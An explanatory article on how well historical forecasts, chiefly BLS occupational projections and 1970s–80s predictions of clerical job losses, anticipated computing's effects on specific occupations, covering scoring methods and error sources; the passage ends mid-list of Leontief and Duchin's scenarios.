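# How accurate were past forecasts of computing's effects on specific occupations?

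## What was forecast, and how a forecast about an occupation is scored

An occupation is a kind of job, such as bank teller, typist or machinist, while an industry is a line of business that employs people, such as banking. People have been forecasting how computers would affect particular occupations since companies began buying them in the 1950s. Handel (2022), in an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), recounts that some observers in the 1950s and 1960s expected computers and factory automation to cause massive job losses. Congress held hearings and a presidential commission wrote a multivolume report, but interest faded once growth picked up in the late 1960s and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent. Cheap microprocessors revived the worry in offices in the 1980s, and robots and machine learning revived it again after 2010.

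### Who forecast, and what they forecast

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has the longest record of forecasting employment by occupation. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal 1999), a history by the official who then ran the programme, dates its first published figures to 1960. These covered only broad groups, such as clerical and sales workers. BLS first published figures for detailed occupations in 1966, in an appendix to the presidential commission's report, and from then on published a new set every other year. It calls these figures projections. Each projection runs from a base year, whose employment BLS can estimate from surveys, to a target year usually 10 to 15 years later. BLS uses the projections in its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a careers guide for students and jobseekers.

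Academic modellers also began making forecasts when computers reached the office. In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, Hunt and Hunt (1986) reviewed their work for a National Academy of Sciences panel on technology and women's employment. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin's forecasts covered every major occupational group in the economy, while others covered only office industries or banking and insurance. Trade unions and popular authors also made claims, which were often larger and vaguer.

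The claims came in different units. BLS and the modellers mostly gave a number of jobs, or an occupation's share of all jobs, at a stated date. Other writers counted "jobs at risk". The best-known such figure is the estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation. This estimate is close to a measure of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work a technology could perform or assist, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

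A claim can be checked against employment statistics only if it gives an occupation, a size and a date. The mid-1980s magazine articles that predicted the "paperless" office would arrive soon, as Hunt and Hunt describe them, gave none of these. An estimate of "jobs at risk" gives a size, but not how many fewer workers there will be by a given year. Handel treats the estimate of 47 percent of jobs at risk as a forecast decline over two decades, which would require a typical occupation to shrink by about 25 percent per decade. One can fairly object that a job at risk is not a job lost, but the estimate can't be scored without some such conversion.

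A forecast can define an occupation too broadly. Some estimates of the jobs that self-driving trucks threaten use a category of three million workers that includes delivery drivers who also sell. Handel points out that there are 1.7 million heavy and tractor-trailer drivers, and that some of them, such as cement truck drivers, never drive the long highway routes that suit the technology best.

### The accounting

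BLS builds up an occupation's employment from the industries that hire it. The central quantity is the staffing ratio, an occupation's share of all jobs in an industry:

employment in an occupation = the sum, over all industries, of (industry employment × staffing ratio)

Suppose insurance has 1,000,000 jobs and hospitals have 2,000,000. If form clerks, an invented occupation, hold 8 percent of the insurance jobs and 1 percent of the hospital jobs (their staffing ratios), there are 80,000 in insurance and 20,000 in hospitals, or 100,000 in total if no other industry employs them. BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview* describes the same arithmetic on a larger scale. The agency's economists project the labour force and total output, then the output of each industry, then the employment needed to produce it. Finally, they divide each industry's jobs among occupations, after researching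 what might change those shares.

Splitting the forecast this way shows where an error arose, and sometimes reveals errors that the total conceals. Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, reran those projections twice, once with the true industry totals and once with the true staffing ratios. BLS had projected 290,000 file clerks for 2000, which matched the actual number because two errors cancelled. The projection would have missed by 12.1 percent with the true industry totals and the projected staffing ratios, and by 10.6 percent with the true staffing ratios and the projected industry totals.

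The cut in labour that a new machine allows for the same output is the product of three quantities. The first is the share of the occupation's working time spent on tasks the machine can do. The second, labour saving, is the share of that time the machine removes. The third, adoption, is the share of workers or firms using the machine at a given date. Suppose filling in forms takes 80 percent of a form clerk's day, a computer halves that time, and half of all clerks have one. Then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so offices can produce as many forms as last year with 20 percent fewer clerks.

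Whether 20 percent of the jobs disappear depends on the demand response, which is how much more of a service people buy or use when technology makes it cheaper or better. If offices process the same number of forms as before, employment falls from 100,000 to 80,000. If they process a quarter more, it stays at 100,000 (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The demand response can affect either part of the accounting. An insurer that sells more policies hires more workers in every occupation, while one that produces more paper per policy needs a higher staffing ratio. Growth in population and incomes also adds to demand, regardless of the technology.

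Hunt and Hunt traced this chain for office automation. They noted that firms may use part of the gain to improve quality rather than reduce headcount, as when firms with word processors stopped tolerating typing errors in routine letters. They also noted that a fall in employment doesn't translate directly into layoffs, because some workers leave anyway. They knew of no formal estimate of how strongly demand for office output responds to its price. So in 1986 anyone forecasting clerical jobs had to guess the size of that response, which decides whether employment rises or falls.

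### Four measures and one example

Suppose that in 1985 a forecaster predicted that the number of form clerks would fall from 100,000 to 80,000 by 1995, but the actual number in 1995 was 90,000. The forecaster was right about how much labor computers would save per form, but the forecast was too low because offices processed an eighth more forms in 1995 than in 1985.

The forecast was right about the direction, since employment fell, but the projected fall of 20 percent was twice the actual fall of 10 percent. The absolute percent error is the gap between forecast and actual employment, ignoring its sign, divided by actual employment in the target year. Here that is 10,000 divided by 90,000, or 11 percent.

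The last test is comparison with a naive forecast, a simple rule that a real forecast should beat. If the number of form clerks had grown by 10,000 in the decade before 1985, adding another 10,000 would have given 110,000, an error of 22 percent. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, used this kind of extrapolation because no other organisation published projections to compare with those of the BLS. They also used the simpler rule that nothing changes, which gives 100,000 form clerks and an error of 11 percent, the same as the forecaster's. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* now holds each occupation's share of all jobs constant. If total employment had grown by 20 percent over the decade, this rule would give 120,000 form clerks and an error of 33 percent. The forecaster therefore beats two naive rules and ties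 with the third, so a claim to have beaten "the naive forecast" means little unless we know which rule was used.

The measures can also rank forecasts differently. In Rosenthal's example, BLS projects that an occupation of 100,000 will grow to 105,000, but it shrinks to 95,000. The projection gets the direction wrong, yet its error is 10.5 percent, slightly smaller than that of the form-clerk forecast, which got the direction right.

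Absolute percent error penalizes a forecast far more for missing an occupation's collapse than for predicting one that never happens. An underestimate can score no worse than 100 percent, which is the error for forecasting that an occupation will disappear when it survives intact. A forecast of 100,000 jobs when only 10,000 remain scores 900 percent. Forecasts about computers should therefore also be scored on direction and size.

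There is no agreed threshold for a good score. In his introduction to Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri's *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (1997), Rosenthal proposed a practical test, which counts a projection as accurate enough if its users would have made the same decisions with a perfect one. That is sensible, but the result depends on the user. A student choosing a career may need to know only whether an occupation will grow or shrink, while a college deciding how many typing teachers to hire also needs to know by how much.

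### Why the date matters

A forecast should be scored at its target year first, and what followed should be reported after that. Suppose a more alarmed forecaster had predicted 50,000 form clerks for 1995, when 90,000 were at work, an error of 44 percent. If employment kept falling and reached 50,000 in 2010, calling that forecaster right and the other too cautious would overlook the student who stayed away from the work in 1985 because of the forecast, and so gave up 25 years in which more than half of the jobs were still there. If forecasters get credit whenever a decline finally arrives, a forecast of decline can never be counted as wrong, only as early. The later history still helps to separate a forecaster who misjudged what the machine could do from one who misjudged how fast people would adopt it.

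Rosenthal notes that BLS described 1975, the target year of its first detailed projections, as "a year in the mid-1970s" in which the stated assumptions held. He adds that two sets of projections that underestimated total employment by 4.4 and 5.6 percent would have missed by less than 1 percent if compared with employment two years before their target years. Since the business cycle can move employment by that much, a year or two of slack seems reasonable, provided that nobody picks the year after seeing which one makes the forecast look most accurate.

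The business cycle complicates scoring because BLS does not try to forecast it. According to BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter of the agency's handbook of methods, each figure is "a projection and not a forecast". It assumes roughly full employment in the target year, no major war or pandemic, and no significant change in law. When the target year falls in or just after a recession, the projection can miss for reasons unrelated to technology. Stekler and Thomas concluded that projections for a single target year should not be judged by closeness alone, and preferred to ask whether they had captured the ranking of growth rates and the shifts between occupations. Because of the pandemic, BLS did not score its 2010–20 projections.

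A slump in the base year also distorts the score, because later growth includes the recovery. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* attributes much of the gap between projected and actual growth for 2014–24 to recovery from the Great Recession of 2007–09 and from the pandemic. Job losses in a recession can also be mistaken for the effect of a machine. US clerical employment fell between 1981 and 1982, which Hunt and Hunt identify as the only true annual fall in a quarter of a century. The fall came just as microcomputers were attracting wide public interest, but also during the deepest recession since the 1930s. In 1984, nobody could tell from the figures how much of it was due to each.

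### What the employment figures can and cannot show

The figure used for actual employment is itself a survey estimate. In Rosenthal's example, BLS projects that an occupation will have 11,000 workers and its survey later finds 10,000, an error of 10 percent. If the survey has a standard error of 10 percent, the true figure could easily be 11,000, which would make the projection exactly right.

Different surveys also count different things. The Current Population Survey asks households and counts each person once, in the job where they work the most hours. The Occupational Employment Statistics survey asks employers and counts jobs, so someone with two jobs appears twice. In 1978 the two totals differed by about 10 percent, as large as many of the errors that evaluators try to measure. People also inflate their job titles, so households report more accountants, relative to bookkeepers, than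 employers do.

Reclassification, a change in the official job categories that makes figures from different years hard to compare, is the worst problem in scoring forecasts about computers. Statisticians first counted word processor operators as typists, then moved them into the keypunch operators' category in 1982. That change alone lowered measured typist employment. The number of stenographers fell as executives adopted dictation machines, but the amount of dictation seems to have grown, with secretaries and transcribers typing it up under other titles. BLS placed electrical and electronics engineers among its 20 fastest-growing occupations for 1988–2000 and missed by 66.7 percent, in part because its surveys counted computer engineers separately from 1989. Several other computing jobs had no category of their own in 1988.

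Evaluators usually drop any occupation whose definition has changed. The table uses Rosenthal's counts for the first four periods and Alpert and Auyer's for the last.

| Projection period | Occupations projected | Occupations scored | Share scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 162 | 76 | 47% |
| 1970–80 | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| 1980–90 | 687 | 132 | 19% |
| 1984–95 | 500 | 348 | 70% |
| 1988–2000 | 500 | 338 | 68% |

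BLS also never scored its occupational projections for 1985 or its 1982–95 set, and *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) omits occupations for the target years 2006, 2008 and 2010. Reclassification doesn't explain every gap. For 2000, Alpert and Auyer also left out catch-all categories and occupations with 25,000 workers or fewer in 1988. Still, the gaps are unlikely to be random, because statisticians redraw categories when the work changes. The occupations that computers altered most are therefore probably the most likely to drop out of the scoring. For the 2014–24 evaluation, BLS kept every occupation by mapping the old categories onto the new ones, but it had to estimate how some of the old categories had split.

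### Which forecasts people remember

Selection is a separate problem that better statistics would not fix. Famous forecasts are not a random sample. A book that predicts the end of office work gets reviewed and, if the offices stay full, cited as a cautionary tale. A projection that the number of paralegals would rise from 83,000 to 145,000, when the outcome was 141,000, gets no such attention. Judging forecasters by the famous cases will therefore tend to make them look wilder than they were. Starting instead from occupations that collapsed, and checking whether forecasters predicted it, will almost inevitably turn up misses.

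The occupations that writers choose as examples are just as unrepresentative. Handel collected 27 that widely cited works on automation had used to illustrate what robots and AI were doing or would soon do. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, a little faster than employment overall. Only about 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade between 1999 and 2018, and they tended to be small. The median occupation has about 54,000 workers, or 0.03 percent of US jobs, so even if it disappeared, total employment would barely change.

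The best way to avoid selection bias is to use forecasts that cover all occupations. BLS projected hundreds of occupations at a time, including the many that nobody was worried about, and published its projections before anyone knew which would become famous. Reclassification of occupations has left gaps in the record, but it is still the closest thing there is to a fair sample.

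## The record of the official US occupational projections

The first *Occupational Outlook Handbook* came out in 1949, according to BLS. Until the 1960s, BLS published the forecasts behind it in words, such as "continued rapid growth is expected". According to Rosenthal, each analyst forecast his or her own occupations independently, usually by extending past employment or tying it to population growth. In 1966 BLS put most occupations into a single table of industries and occupations, so that the forecasts for separate jobs had to be consistent with one forecast for the whole economy. BLS has changed its data and models many times since but has kept that table.

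### How BLS builds a projection

BLS first projects the labour force. It takes the Census Bureau's population projection for each age and sex group, multiplies it by the share of the group that BLS expects to be working or looking for work (the participation rate), and adds up the results. In the 1970s BLS then subtracted the armed forces and an allowance for unemployment, and employment in all occupations had to fit within what remained. For 1980 it projected a labour force of 100.7 million, subtracted 2.7 million for the armed forces, and assumed that 3 percent of the remaining 98 million would be unemployed, which left 95.1 million people in jobs.

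Carey and Kasunic (1982), in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, compared these figures with the outcome. More women entered the labour force than BLS had expected, so its figure for the civilian labour force was 6.4 percent too low. Unemployment averaged 7.1 percent, not the 3 percent in the projections. The two errors partly offset each other, and BLS underestimated total employment by only 2.2 percent. Errors also offset each other in its labour force projection for 2000. BLS projected 141.1 million and the outcome was 140.9 million, but Stekler and Thomas show that the Census Bureau's population figure was too low and BLS's participation rates were too high. With the true population, those rates would have given 144.7 million.

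BLS's economists next project employment in each industry. They estimate what households, businesses, governments and foreign buyers will spend on each kind of product. They then use an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other, to work out how much each industry must produce, including supplies for other industries, such as the steel for cars and the iron ore and coal for steel. They divide each industry's output by its projected output per hour to get the hours of work needed, and from that the number of jobs. A machine that makes a whole industry more productive affects the projection at this stage.

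Finally, BLS divides each industry's jobs among occupations. For 1988–2000 it used a table of 258 industries and 491 occupations. The starting staffing ratios came mostly from a survey of employers, which had replaced the ten-yearly census as the main source around 1980. Analysts examined how and why each ratio had changed, then judged whether the same causes would have more, less or the same effect in future. A technology that replaces one kind of worker but not others affects the projection at this step. Analysts projected a few occupations separately and fitted the results into the table. For example, they projected the number of schoolteachers from enrolment and the ratio of pupils to teachers.

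To keep these judgments consistent, BLS gave its analysts a scale. For 1988–2000, a change of 5 to 9 percent in a staffing ratio was "small", 10 to 19 percent was "moderate", and 20 percent or more was "significant". Over 12 years, industry growth could offset even a significant cut. The invented form clerks, for example, hold 8 percent of 1,000,000 insurance jobs, or 80,000. If an analyst expects computers to have a significant effect and cuts the ratio by a fifth, to 6.4 percent, but insurance grows by a quarter, to 1,250,000 jobs, there are still 80,000 form clerks. BLS expected total employment to grow by 15.3 percent. In an industry growing at that rate, BLS would project an occupation to shrink only if an analyst cut its ratio by more than 13 percent.

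### How large the errors were

Alpert and Auyer scored 338 of the occupations that BLS had projected for 2000 and found a mean absolute percent error of 23.2 percent. The error was below 20 percent for 197 occupations, which had almost 74 percent of the employment, and above 40 percent for 57 occupations, which had about 7 percent. Employment grew by 21.7 percent, and BLS underestimated total employment by 7.6 million jobs, or 5.3 percent.

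Projections were much more accurate for large occupations. The mean error was 32.7 percent for occupations with 25,000 to 50,000 workers and 14.8 percent for those with more than 600,000. Part of the reason is that surveys measure small occupations poorly, so both the trend used to make the projection and the outcome used to evaluate it are noisy. Large occupations, such as general office clerks, also span many industries, so errors in different industries are more likely to cancel out.

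The other evaluations produced similar averages. The table combines Rosenthal's figures for the first four periods with Alpert and Auyer's for the last. Its final column shows how many of the occupations that moved in the wrong direction shrank when BLS had expected growth.

| Projection period | Mean absolute percent error | Direction right | Wrong direction because of a missed decline |
|---|---|---|---|
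| 1960–75 | 20.8% | 84% | 11 of 12 |
| 1970–80 | 22.4% | 78% | 12 of 14 |
| 1980–90 | 21.1% | 81% | 24 of 25 |
| 1984–95 | 24.0% | 72% | 80 of 96 |
| 1988–2000 | 23.2% | about 70% | 74 of 104 |

Rosenthal concluded that accuracy had not improved, although BLS had acquired better data, a larger model and decades of experience. The evaluations show no sign of improvement, but the comparison is too rough to rule it out. The last two evaluations covered many more occupations, including small ones that are harder to forecast, and the 1980–90 row is based on fewer than a fifth of the occupations that BLS projected.

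### Direction, and the declines that BLS missed

The projected direction of change, like its size, should be compared with a benchmark. Of the 338 occupations scored for 2000, 232 grew, so a 1988 forecast that every occupation would grow would have been right 69 percent of the time, about as often as BLS. The same forecast would have been right 72 percent of the time for 1970–80, against 78 percent for BLS, and 66 percent for 1984–95, against 72 percent. Most occupations grow when the economy does, so a forecaster can show skill mainly by identifying the ones that will shrink.

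BLS projected a decline for only 32 of the 106 occupations that shrank in the period covered by its projections for 2000. For 1980, it had foreseen 6 of 18. Even so, occupations that BLS expected to decline were more likely to shrink than the rest. Of the 62 such occupations scored for 2000, about half shrank, compared with 27 percent of those it expected to grow and 31 percent of all occupations. The other 30 of the 62 grew.

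Projections of the largest job losses were no more reliable. Alpert and Auyer listed the 20 occupations that BLS expected to lose the most jobs, and half of them grew. Many of those that grew were factory and warehouse occupations, where BLS had overestimated automation, but it had underestimated automation's effect on secretaries and typists. Overall, BLS expected too little change of almost every kind, and it sometimes expected change in the wrong occupations.

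### Where the errors arose

Alpert and Auyer's two reruns, which exposed the cancelling errors for file clerks, also show that the mean error across all 338 occupations came mainly from the projected staffing ratios, which describe how each industry divides its jobs among occupations. Using the true staffing ratios cut the mean error from 23.2 to 9.3 percent, while using the true industry totals cut it only to 22.6 percent.

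Staffing ratios were the main source of error for 54 percent of occupations and industry totals for 21 percent, with the rest split about evenly. BLS overestimated aerospace engineers by 67 percent, mostly because it expected the aerospace industry to grow slightly when it shrank by about 3.9 percent a year. With the correct industry totals, the error would have been 12 percent. BLS overestimated service station attendants by 137 percent, and correct industry totals would have reduced the error only to 127 percent. Petrol stations were still open, but customers were pumping their own petrol and getting their repairs done elsewhere.

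A projected staffing ratio can be wrong for reasons other than technology. When a manufacturer contracts out its cleaning, cleaners' share of manufacturing jobs falls although no machine has replaced anyone. Alpert and Auyer attributed some of the errors to outsourcing and the growth of temporary-help agencies. They also used 1998 ratios as the actual figures because the government had reorganised its job categories by 2000, so their test leaves out the last two years of change.

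The averages also give small occupations as much weight as large ones. BLS ran the same two simulations on its 1984–95 projections and weighted the errors by employment. The error was 7.7 percent with the true industry totals and 5.6 percent with the true staffing ratios, a much narrower gap than in the unweighted results. The staffing ratios were the weaker part of both projections, but errors in projected industry growth mattered almost as much when weighted by employment.

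### Why the projections were too cautious

BLS expected more than two-thirds of the 338 occupations to grow by between 0 and 30 percent, and 37 percent of them did. It expected five to grow by more than 60 percent, and 39 did. It projected average growth of 55 percent for the 20 occupations it expected to grow fastest, while the 20 that grew fastest averaged 110 percent. Rosenthal and the other BLS evaluators call this pattern conservatism.

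Even a sensible forecaster would produce some of the gap between projected and actual growth. If nobody can tell which of ten similar occupations will double and which will halve, the best guess for each is somewhere near the average, so the outcomes will vary more than the guesses. The 101 occupations that BLS projected to grow "about as fast as average" fit this pattern. Twenty declined, 22 grew much faster than average, and the rest fell in between.

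But that excuse doesn't work for the occupations where BLS made a definite prediction. It expected 66 occupations to grow "faster than average", by 20 to 30 percent, but 32 grew by more than that and only 6 landed in the range. When BLS predicted faster growth, it was usually right about the direction but should have predicted more. Total employment also grew more than projected, which explains part of the underestimate but makes the declines BLS missed harder to excuse.

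The caution came partly from an earlier evaluation, in which Carey and Kasunic reran the 1980 projections with the 1970 staffing ratios left unchanged. The mean error was 22.9 percent, hardly worse than the 22.4 percent BLS got by projecting changes in the ratios, and the unchanged ratios did better for half of the 64 occupations. BLS concluded that extending old staffing trends was of little use. In its projections for 1990, it changed a ratio only when detailed analysis gave a reason to, so it left more of them fixed. Rosenthal's *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment* (1992) found that BLS had projected average growth for too many occupations and had underestimated most of those it expected to grow rapidly.

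The scale for analysts' judgments also limited the size of projected changes, since a change counted as "significant" from 20 percent. In the early 1990s BLS widened the scale, classing changes of up to 10 percent as small and 20 to 35 percent as large, and adding a category for 50 percent or more. Social pressure may have mattered too. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, report that BLS staff saw projecting a big staffing change as "going out on a limb", and Rosenthal thought there had been a reluctance to project declines. For 1996–2006 BLS projected declines in 125 occupations, far more than it had in the mid-1980s.

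It is unclear how much the wider scale helped. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that BLS still often gets the direction right but has historically understated the total shift in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three.

### The missed growth of skilled work

Cautious projections for individual occupations can add up to a wrong picture of the whole workforce. In August 1981 BLS projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would account for 28 percent of employment growth between 1978 and 1990. Bishop and Carter found that the share was 52 percent by 1989. BLS had expected operatives (mostly machine operators), labourers, farm labourers and service workers to account for 34 percent of the growth, but they accounted for 9 percent. Some analysts had used these projections as evidence that technology was shifting jobs towards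 low-skilled work, so the error affected public debate as well as career advice.

The largest error was for managers. BLS projected growth of 20 percent, but the household survey recorded 57 percent, a difference of 3.4 million jobs. Bishop and Carter attributed the errors mainly to the fixed staffing ratios. BLS had only one round of its new employer survey for most states, so it had no reliable trend to extend. They also suspected that the spread of microcomputers and the large trade deficit had together sped up the shift to skilled work, which would have been hard to foresee in 1981.

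The size of the error depends partly on the survey used. Bishop and Carter relied on the household survey, in which people describe their own jobs. When they used the employer survey instead, the shortfall for professional and technical workers disappeared, but the shortfall for managers was almost unchanged. In the employer survey, professional, technical and managerial jobs accounted for 38.5 percent of job growth from 1984 to 1995, slightly more than the 35.5 percent projected. Bishop and Carter had expected the projections for 1995 to be far too low.

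By 2000 the error had reversed. Alpert and Auyer's figures imply that BLS expected these three groups to account for 41 percent of job growth, but they accounted for 38 percent. BLS expected operators, fabricators and labourers to account for 1 percent, but they accounted for almost 9 percent. Underestimating skilled work was therefore a serious error in the projections of the early 1980s, but it doesn't seem to have persisted, at least in the data that BLS itself used.

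### Did the projections beat a naive forecast?

Evaluators disagree about whether BLS's projections were more accurate than naive forecasts, partly because they chose different naive forecasts. Carey and Kasunic extended the straight-line trend in each occupation's past employment, in most cases from 1962 to 1970, out to 1980. The trend line came closer than BLS for 46 of 64 occupations, but BLS made fewer large errors. One line projected a negative number of locomotive engineers' helpers. The average errors were about equal, and when Carey and Kasunic weighted them by employment, BLS's was slightly lower, at 14.1 percent against 15.1 percent.

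Bishop and Carter projected employment in 12 broad occupational groups to 1989 by assuming that each group's share of employment would keep changing at its 1972–1980 rate. Their mean error was 6.5 percent. The 1981 BLS projections had a mean error of 13.3 percent, only slightly better than the 13.6 percent from assuming that every group would grow at the same rate.

There are two reasons to discount that result a little. The extrapolation started from 1980 and the BLS projections from 1978, so BLS had to look further ahead. Unemployment was also high in 1980, which depressed blue-collar employment and exaggerated the trend towards skilled work. That trend then happened to speed up, which made the extrapolation more accurate. When Bishop and Carter corrected for unemployment, which they thought the better method in principle, the extrapolation's error rose to 8.4 percent, still well below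 BLS's. They also found that BLS had done much better in the 1970s, when it extended past trends in staffing ratios unless it had a reason not to. Its mean errors for broad groups were 4.4 percent for 1966–75 and 6.8 percent for 1970–80.

Stekler and Thomas judged the projections for 2000 more favourably. Their main naive forecast assumed that each group would repeat its growth between 1976 and 1988. BLS was clearly more accurate for the nine broad occupational groups, with a mean error of 5.9 percent against 13.8 percent for the naive forecast. For 174 industries the errors were 18.8 and 24.6 percent, but weighting by size nearly closed the gap, and the naive forecast ranked the industries by growth rate as well as BLS did. Their overall conclusion that BLS was in most cases comparable to a naive forecast rests mainly on the industry and labour force results.

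The naive forecast, which extrapolates past growth rates, was also weaker than it had been in the 1980s. The labour force grew by about 2 percent a year between 1976 and 1988, and the forecast extrapolated that pace even though it could not continue as population growth slowed. But the forecast also failed when Stekler and Thomas applied it to shares of employment, as Bishop and Carter had done. The shifts between occupations in the 1970s had continued into the next decade, while those of 1976–88 did not continue as neatly after 1988. The naive forecast beat BLS in one decade and lost to it in the next, so it is hard to recommend either as a general rule.

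The results were less favorable to BLS for detailed occupations. Stekler and Thomas could not extend past trends for the 338 occupations because job definitions had changed, so they compared the BLS projections with a rule that each occupation keeps its 1988 share of all jobs. They scored both with a dissimilarity index, the percentage of jobs that would have to move between occupations to make the forecast mix match the actual one. The index was 7.6 for BLS and 8.4 for the rule, so the BLS error was only about a tenth smaller. The projected growth rates did put occupations in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

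### Two studies, one set of occupations, different errors

The two evaluations for 2000 contradict each other. Alpert and Auyer report a mean error of 23.2 percent for the 338 occupations, while Stekler and Thomas report 45.2 percent. Weighted by employment, the mean errors are 4.4 percent and 15.0 percent, respectively.

Alpert and Auyer's own list of errors resolves most of the conflict between the reported averages. Even if every occupation with an error below 60 percent had the largest error in its band, the unweighted average could not exceed about 28 percent, so 45.2 percent must be wrong. The employment-weighted average of 4.4 percent can't be right either, because over a quarter of employment was in occupations with errors of 20 percent or more, and the bands imply a weighted average of at least 10 percent. The list is consistent with an unweighted average of 23.2 percent and a weighted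 average of 15.0 percent, so those are the figures to use.

### The long view and the latest scores

The economist Maxim Massenkoff's comparison covers the longest period. According to an episode of NPR's *The Indicator from Planet Money*, he compared BLS forecasts from the 1940s to the 1990s with what happened to employment and found a strong correlation. This is compatible with the findings above, because a correlation measures whether the occupations with better forecasts did better. A forecaster who predicted half of every change would still get a perfect correlation. For the years before BLS published numbers, a comparison can test little else. His result suggests that the *Handbook* was useful for choosing between occupations, even when it was a poor guide to how many jobs there would be.

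In its most recent evaluation, BLS reports that it correctly projected growth or decline for 86 percent of occupational groups over 2014–24. That is much higher than 70 percent, but it covers groups, not detailed occupations. The figure probably refers to the 22 major civilian groups in the official classification, since 19 of 22 is 86 percent. If so, the comparable figure for 2000 is 8 of 9 major groups, or 89 percent, and accuracy has not improved.

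The direction of employment change is much easier to project for groups of occupations than for single occupations, because opposite errors within a group cancel. Rosenthal reported that BLS had always projected the right direction for major groups. For 1968–80 he counted operatives and labourers as one group. BLS expected their combined employment to grow by 8 percent, and it grew by 7 percent. Carey and Kasunic evaluated the two separately, using BLS projections from a 1970 base. BLS had expected employment of operatives to grow by 11 percent, but it fell by 0.7 percent. BLS had also expected employment of labourers outside farming to fall by 0.6 percent, but it grew by almost 20 percent.

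## How the forecasts of mass office job loss were calculated

BLS's projections usually erred by expecting too little change. Other forecasters of the 1970s and 1980s expected large changes, especially for clerical workers. The official clerical category included secretaries, typists, filing clerks, bookkeepers, bank tellers and, in most statistics of the time, cashiers. Clerical workers held just under one in ten US jobs in 1940 and one in five by 1980, according to the National Research Council's *Recent Trends in Clerical Employment* (1987). More than a third of employed women did clerical work, so the predicted job losses would have affected many of them.

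When large computers arrived, some forecasters predicted that clerical employment would fall. Instead it rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982) gave two reasons. Ordinary clerical work grew faster than computers eliminated it, and computers made other work affordable, such as reports and analyses that managers had wanted but could not justify paying for. Forecasts in the microprocessor era needed to account for both effects, but most left out the second.

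### The reports of 1978 and 1979

In December 1976 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, asked Simon Nora, a senior finance official, to study how computers would affect French society. Nora and Minc (1978) estimated in *The Computerization of Society* that new systems could cut employment in banks by up to 30 percent over ten years, and in insurance by about 30 percent. They surveyed the main sectors one at a time because they thought economic models were inadequate for the task.

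Nora and Minc forecast that banks would need 30 percent fewer people than their future workload would have required at the old rate of productivity. They expected banks to make this saving by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing staff. Bank staff had been growing by 5 to 10 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, 100 employees become 163 after ten years, and 30 percent fewer than that is 114. Bank employment could therefore have grown by 14 percent even if the forecast was exactly right. A count of French bank staff in 1988 can't settle whether Nora and Minc were right, because nobody knows how many people the banks would have hired without computers.

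They were vaguer about other office work. They wrote that the effect on France's 800,000 secretaries would "certainly be massive" but gave no number. They said the pace of change would depend on resistance. Some insurers had already put off new systems because they feared how their staff would react.

British estimates gave the number of jobs that would be lost. ASTMS, a union for white-collar and technical staff, expected employment in banking and insurance to fall by 45 percent, from 1.1 million to 600,000, by the mid-1990s. Chris Harman's socialist pamphlet *Is a Machine After Your Job?* gives this figure without showing how it was calculated. Next to it, the pamphlet describes an optical reading system at Lloyds Bank that took 2.5 hours to do work that had taken 150 hours on keyboards. The system saved 98 percent of the time, but only on one task, entering data into computers. British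 financial firms still employed roughly a million people in the mid-1990s.

Clive Jenkins, who led ASTMS, and Barrie Sherman, its research director, also wrote *The Collapse of Work* (1979), so the book and the union's estimate are not independent evidence. The book predicted five million unemployed in Britain. Scaled to Canada, that forecast implied 2.5 million unemployed by 1990, more than double the actual number. British unemployment peaked at a little over three million in the mid-1980s, after a deep recession that had little to do with microprocessors.

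Harman also reports a Siemens estimate that 40 percent of German clerical staff, more than two million people, could be redundant by 1985. In 1985 West Germany had about 2.3 million registered unemployed people from all occupations. If Siemens had been right about redundancies, almost all the unemployed would have been former clerks, unless the clerks had found other work at once. Siemens may have meant only that machines could do 40 percent of the work, which would be a claim about exposure.

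The evidence behind these forecasts was thin, and people knew it at the time. In 1982, the US General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed opposing forecasts on automation and unemployment and warned that much of its material was opinion and that it had not verified most of the material.

Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) made the same prediction. His best-known figure, that machines could replace more than 90 million of 124 million US workers, again measures exposure and gives no date for the losses. In Mother Jones' *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?* he described an era in which labour might be "rendered worthless". He also made a claim that people could check, that unemployment and underemployment were growing daily in North America. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, replied that US employers had cut 14 million jobs since 1991 and created 15.5 million. Unemployment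 fell to 4 percent by 2000.

### Inside Leontief and Duchin's model

In 1984 Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University completed *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000* for the National Science Foundation. Their forecast is the most useful of the pessimistic ones because they published their assumptions and covered the whole economy. Leontief had won a Nobel Prize for input-output analysis, which BLS also uses.

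The model starts from BLS's forecast of spending by households, businesses and governments, and uses BLS's method to convert it into each industry's output. It then multiplies that output by a labour coefficient for each occupation, the number of workers needed per unit of output, to get employment. Growing industries also buy more machines, which creates work for the firms that make them.

To represent automation, Leontief and Duchin changed the coefficients by hand. They used case studies and trade literature to judge how much labour robots, computers, computer-controlled machine tools, electronic office equipment and teaching devices would each save, and how fast each would spread. According to *Automation of America's offices* (1985), a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, they set the coefficient for stenographers, typists and secretaries at 0.65 of its 1977 value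 for 1990 and 0.45 of that value for 2000. An industry that needed 100 such workers in 1977 would need 65 in 1990 to produce the same output, or 130 if its output doubled. So the forecast for clerical jobs depended on BLS's projections of demand as well as on the labour the machines were expected to save.

They ran four scenarios:

- Scenario 1 froze technology at its 1980 level.
- Scenario 2 let firms adopt computer-based technology gradually.
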